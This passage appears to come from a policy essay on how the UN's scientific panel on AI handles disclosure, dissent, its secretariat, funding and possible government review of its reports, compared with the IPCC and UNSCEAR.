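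A less drastic solution would be to publish the median estimate of extreme risk with and without the four members. If the median is 2% for all 40 members and 2.5% for the other 36, the four make little difference. If it rises from 2% to 8% without them, a government should know. Publishing both medians would not reveal any individual's answer.

### What the panel has disclosed

Members have to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. In June, Ressa told the General Assembly that they do this continuously, and that the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents. These are sensible precautions, but the public can't check them.

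Other bodies disclose more or have a clearer system. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and that the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN AI panel publish its members' declarations in full and set rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

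Since then, the panel does not appear to have published its members' declarations or any rules of procedure. In October, Tucker and colleagues still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their complaints.

The closest thing to a rule on disagreement is an answer Bengio gave at the June briefing, when the European Union asked how the panel handles it. He said the members had agreed at a meeting in Madrid in April that each could read the finished report and decide whether to sign off on it. The report would state any refusal at the end, and no single member could block the report. Bengio said nobody refused. Ressa added that if a member could not support some wording, "that dissent stays visible".

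This procedure is reasonable for a member who rejects the whole report. It is less useful for one who accepts the report but thinks a sentence on catastrophe is too weak, and readers of the July report can't see any such objection. A spoken answer is also easy to change, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* has published its principles and procedures. According to the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the EU panel must adopt rules that cover voting and review them at least every two years. But it needs its secretariat's agreement to do so, and the UN panel's members would not want to give officials that say.

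### The secretariat and the deadline

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the AI panel's secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunications and education agencies. Oweke writes that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support, because its agencies compete for money and mandates and may give self-serving advice. Governments also did not want this office to run the secretariat, preferring to draw on the broader expertise of the UN agencies that work on AI. Tucker and colleagues also object to the arrangement because the office has its own policy mandate.

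The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its secretariat gives administrative and "other substantive support" on request but does not direct the scientific work. It matters whether that support includes drafting, because an official who writes the first draft of a paragraph reporting an estimate of extreme risk has a great deal of influence over it. Britain asked in June how members and non-members had divided the drafting, but the co-chairs did not answer this in any detail. The panel should also say who drafts its summaries and press releases, because in 1956 an outside editor's version of the radiation findings reached far more people than the geneticists' own.

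Governments also set the deadline. The annual report has to be ready for the Global Dialogue, which next meets in New York in 2027. The most contested findings take the longest to negotiate, so they tend to be cut when the deadline is short, even if no government asks for that. The IPCC's long cycle leaves more time for argument, but a report on AI that took six years would be obsolete by the time it was published.

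The panel is less bound by the calendar when it publishes thematic briefs, which it can release when it chooses. Oweke points out that these get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The panel could report urgent evidence, such as an incident, in a brief and save its members' estimates for the annual report.

### A council of governments

Before the General Assembly created the panel, Oxford researchers Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed giving governments limited power over the text of its annual report. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a council of 40 states, elected by the Assembly for three years. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government would write the report and include all credible positions. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would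 take a two-thirds majority.

They compared the footnotes to reservations, which let a state join a treaty while declaring that it does not accept a particular paragraph. They also thought a yearly report could not wait for the unanimous agreement that the IPCC seeks.

A two-thirds majority of 40 is 27 votes, so a country that wanted to weaken a sentence about its own AI companies would need 26 allies, though it could add a footnote on its own. This is much better than the IPCC's rule, which lets one determined delegation hold up a sentence.

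The plan is weaker against a large bloc. The Group of 77 has 134 of the UN's 193 members. With the same share of the council, it would have about 28 seats, one more than it would need to rewrite any sentence. If its members had voted together in 2014, they could have removed the emissions figures even under such a rule. Morse and colleagues propose reserving some seats for each region and encouraging the election of leading AI countries, which might reduce the bloc's share.

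The council would also have to approve the whole report, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. Fourteen states could therefore threaten to vote against the report unless the experts dropped a paragraph. The rule would be safer if the experts' text were published automatically whenever the vote failed.

The AI Policy Lab (2025), the Swedish group to which Tucker and Dignum belong, proposed a scientific advisory board for oversight and peer review. Scientists are better qualified than diplomats to check an estimate, but their approval does not commit governments to it.

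The Assembly adopted neither plan. According to Oweke, developing countries had argued for a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

### Testing the safeguards

If governments gain a right to review the panel's text, the simplest safeguard is to publish the scientists' version first. Had this been done in 2014, anyone could have compared the two summaries and seen which figures were removed. But governments might feel less bound by an approved text if newspapers had already reported a different one, and journalists would probably ignore the second version. Readers also wouldn't see what the scientists had left out of their draft because they expected governments to object.

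The panel would explain the differences in a log of changes, giving the old and new wording, the state that asked for each change and its reason. An entry for 2014 might have read "figures on emissions by income group removed because the climate convention does not use these groups". Readers could have judged that reason for themselves. For the sentence about loss of control, the entry would name the government that had asked to replace "three of ten" with "some".

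The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an independent reporting service, already attends IPCC sessions and names countries that object. But states also bargain in small groups and corridors, and a government that wants to stay out of the log can ask an ally to object for it. The log would therefore be more reliable evidence of what changed than of who wanted the change.

Printing a state's objection under its name has worked before. UNSCEAR did so in 1958, and the Soviet Union kept supporting the committee after losing the vote. Austria's footnote in 2007 also left the authors' sentence unchanged. The method works only if sentences are hard to delete, because a government that can remove a sentence has no reason to settle for objecting to it. The notes would also need a strict limit. If all 193 member states wrote 100 words each, the notes would total 19,300 words, so states with the same objection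 should share one.

Pooled funding would reduce the influence of individual donors. If four donors each gave $1 million, any of them could threaten to withdraw a quarter of the budget. If forty each gave $100,000 to a common fund, losing one donor would cut the budget by 2.5%. These sums are illustrative, since the panel has not published the real ones. A pool helps much less if one country provides most of the money, and it does not protect the panel from a general shortage. UNSCEAR gets most of its money from the UN's regular budget, but a hiring freeze still helped leave half its posts vacant.

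The timing of donors' payments may matter more. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to fund more in-person meetings, and more than thirty delegations then told the co-chairs what they hoped to read. If donors committed money for the members' full three-year term, they could not cut it after an unwelcome report.

These safeguards mainly protect the text. They would not stop a government from influencing the list of candidates or the mandate, so the panel should also publish who nominated each member and state beside any estimate that the mandate excludes military uses of AI.

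### A panel that governments ignore

The strongest argument for involving governments is that they may otherwise ignore the panel. Oweke warns that isolation from governments can make scientific findings irrelevant to policymakers. Morse and colleagues expect states' support for a report to increase its publicity and its effect on policy. Velasco and colleagues note that the IPCC's assessments, which governments approved, became the scientific foundation for the Paris Agreement.

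The climate example doesn't show that line-by-line approval was necessary. Governments also nominate the IPCC's authors, comment on their drafts and help choose its topics, any of which might have been enough to make them take its findings seriously. Regulators around the world use UNSCEAR's reports, which only its own delegations approve, so a panel can be useful without 195 governments negotiating each sentence.

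The United States is the hardest case because it has many of the leading AI companies, but it voted against the panel's members and was not among the delegations that spoke in June. Giving governments the right to approve reports might bring it back, but under a consensus rule it could then demand the removal of any finding it disliked. If it ignored a report instead, the other 192 governments could still read what the scientists wrote.

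Developing countries have a better claim to a larger role. Many can't afford to assess advanced AI themselves, so they rely more than richer countries do on the panel to answer the questions that matter to them. They asked for a link to the panel and did not get one. They may see its independence as another arrangement made by countries that already have the experts.

Governments could have more influence over which questions the panel studies without having any influence over its findings. The panel could invite every state to submit questions each year, publish the list and explain which ones it declined. Something like this happened informally in June, when Indonesia asked how the panel identifies the most important unanswered scientific questions. Bengio replied that one of them is how to make sure AI systems follow their instructions. A government that has submitted a question has a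 reason to read the answer, and could comment publicly on the draft before the members finish it.

The panel would also need the right to answer questions that no government submits. A country whose companies lead in AI may not want to ask how likely those companies are to lose control of it.
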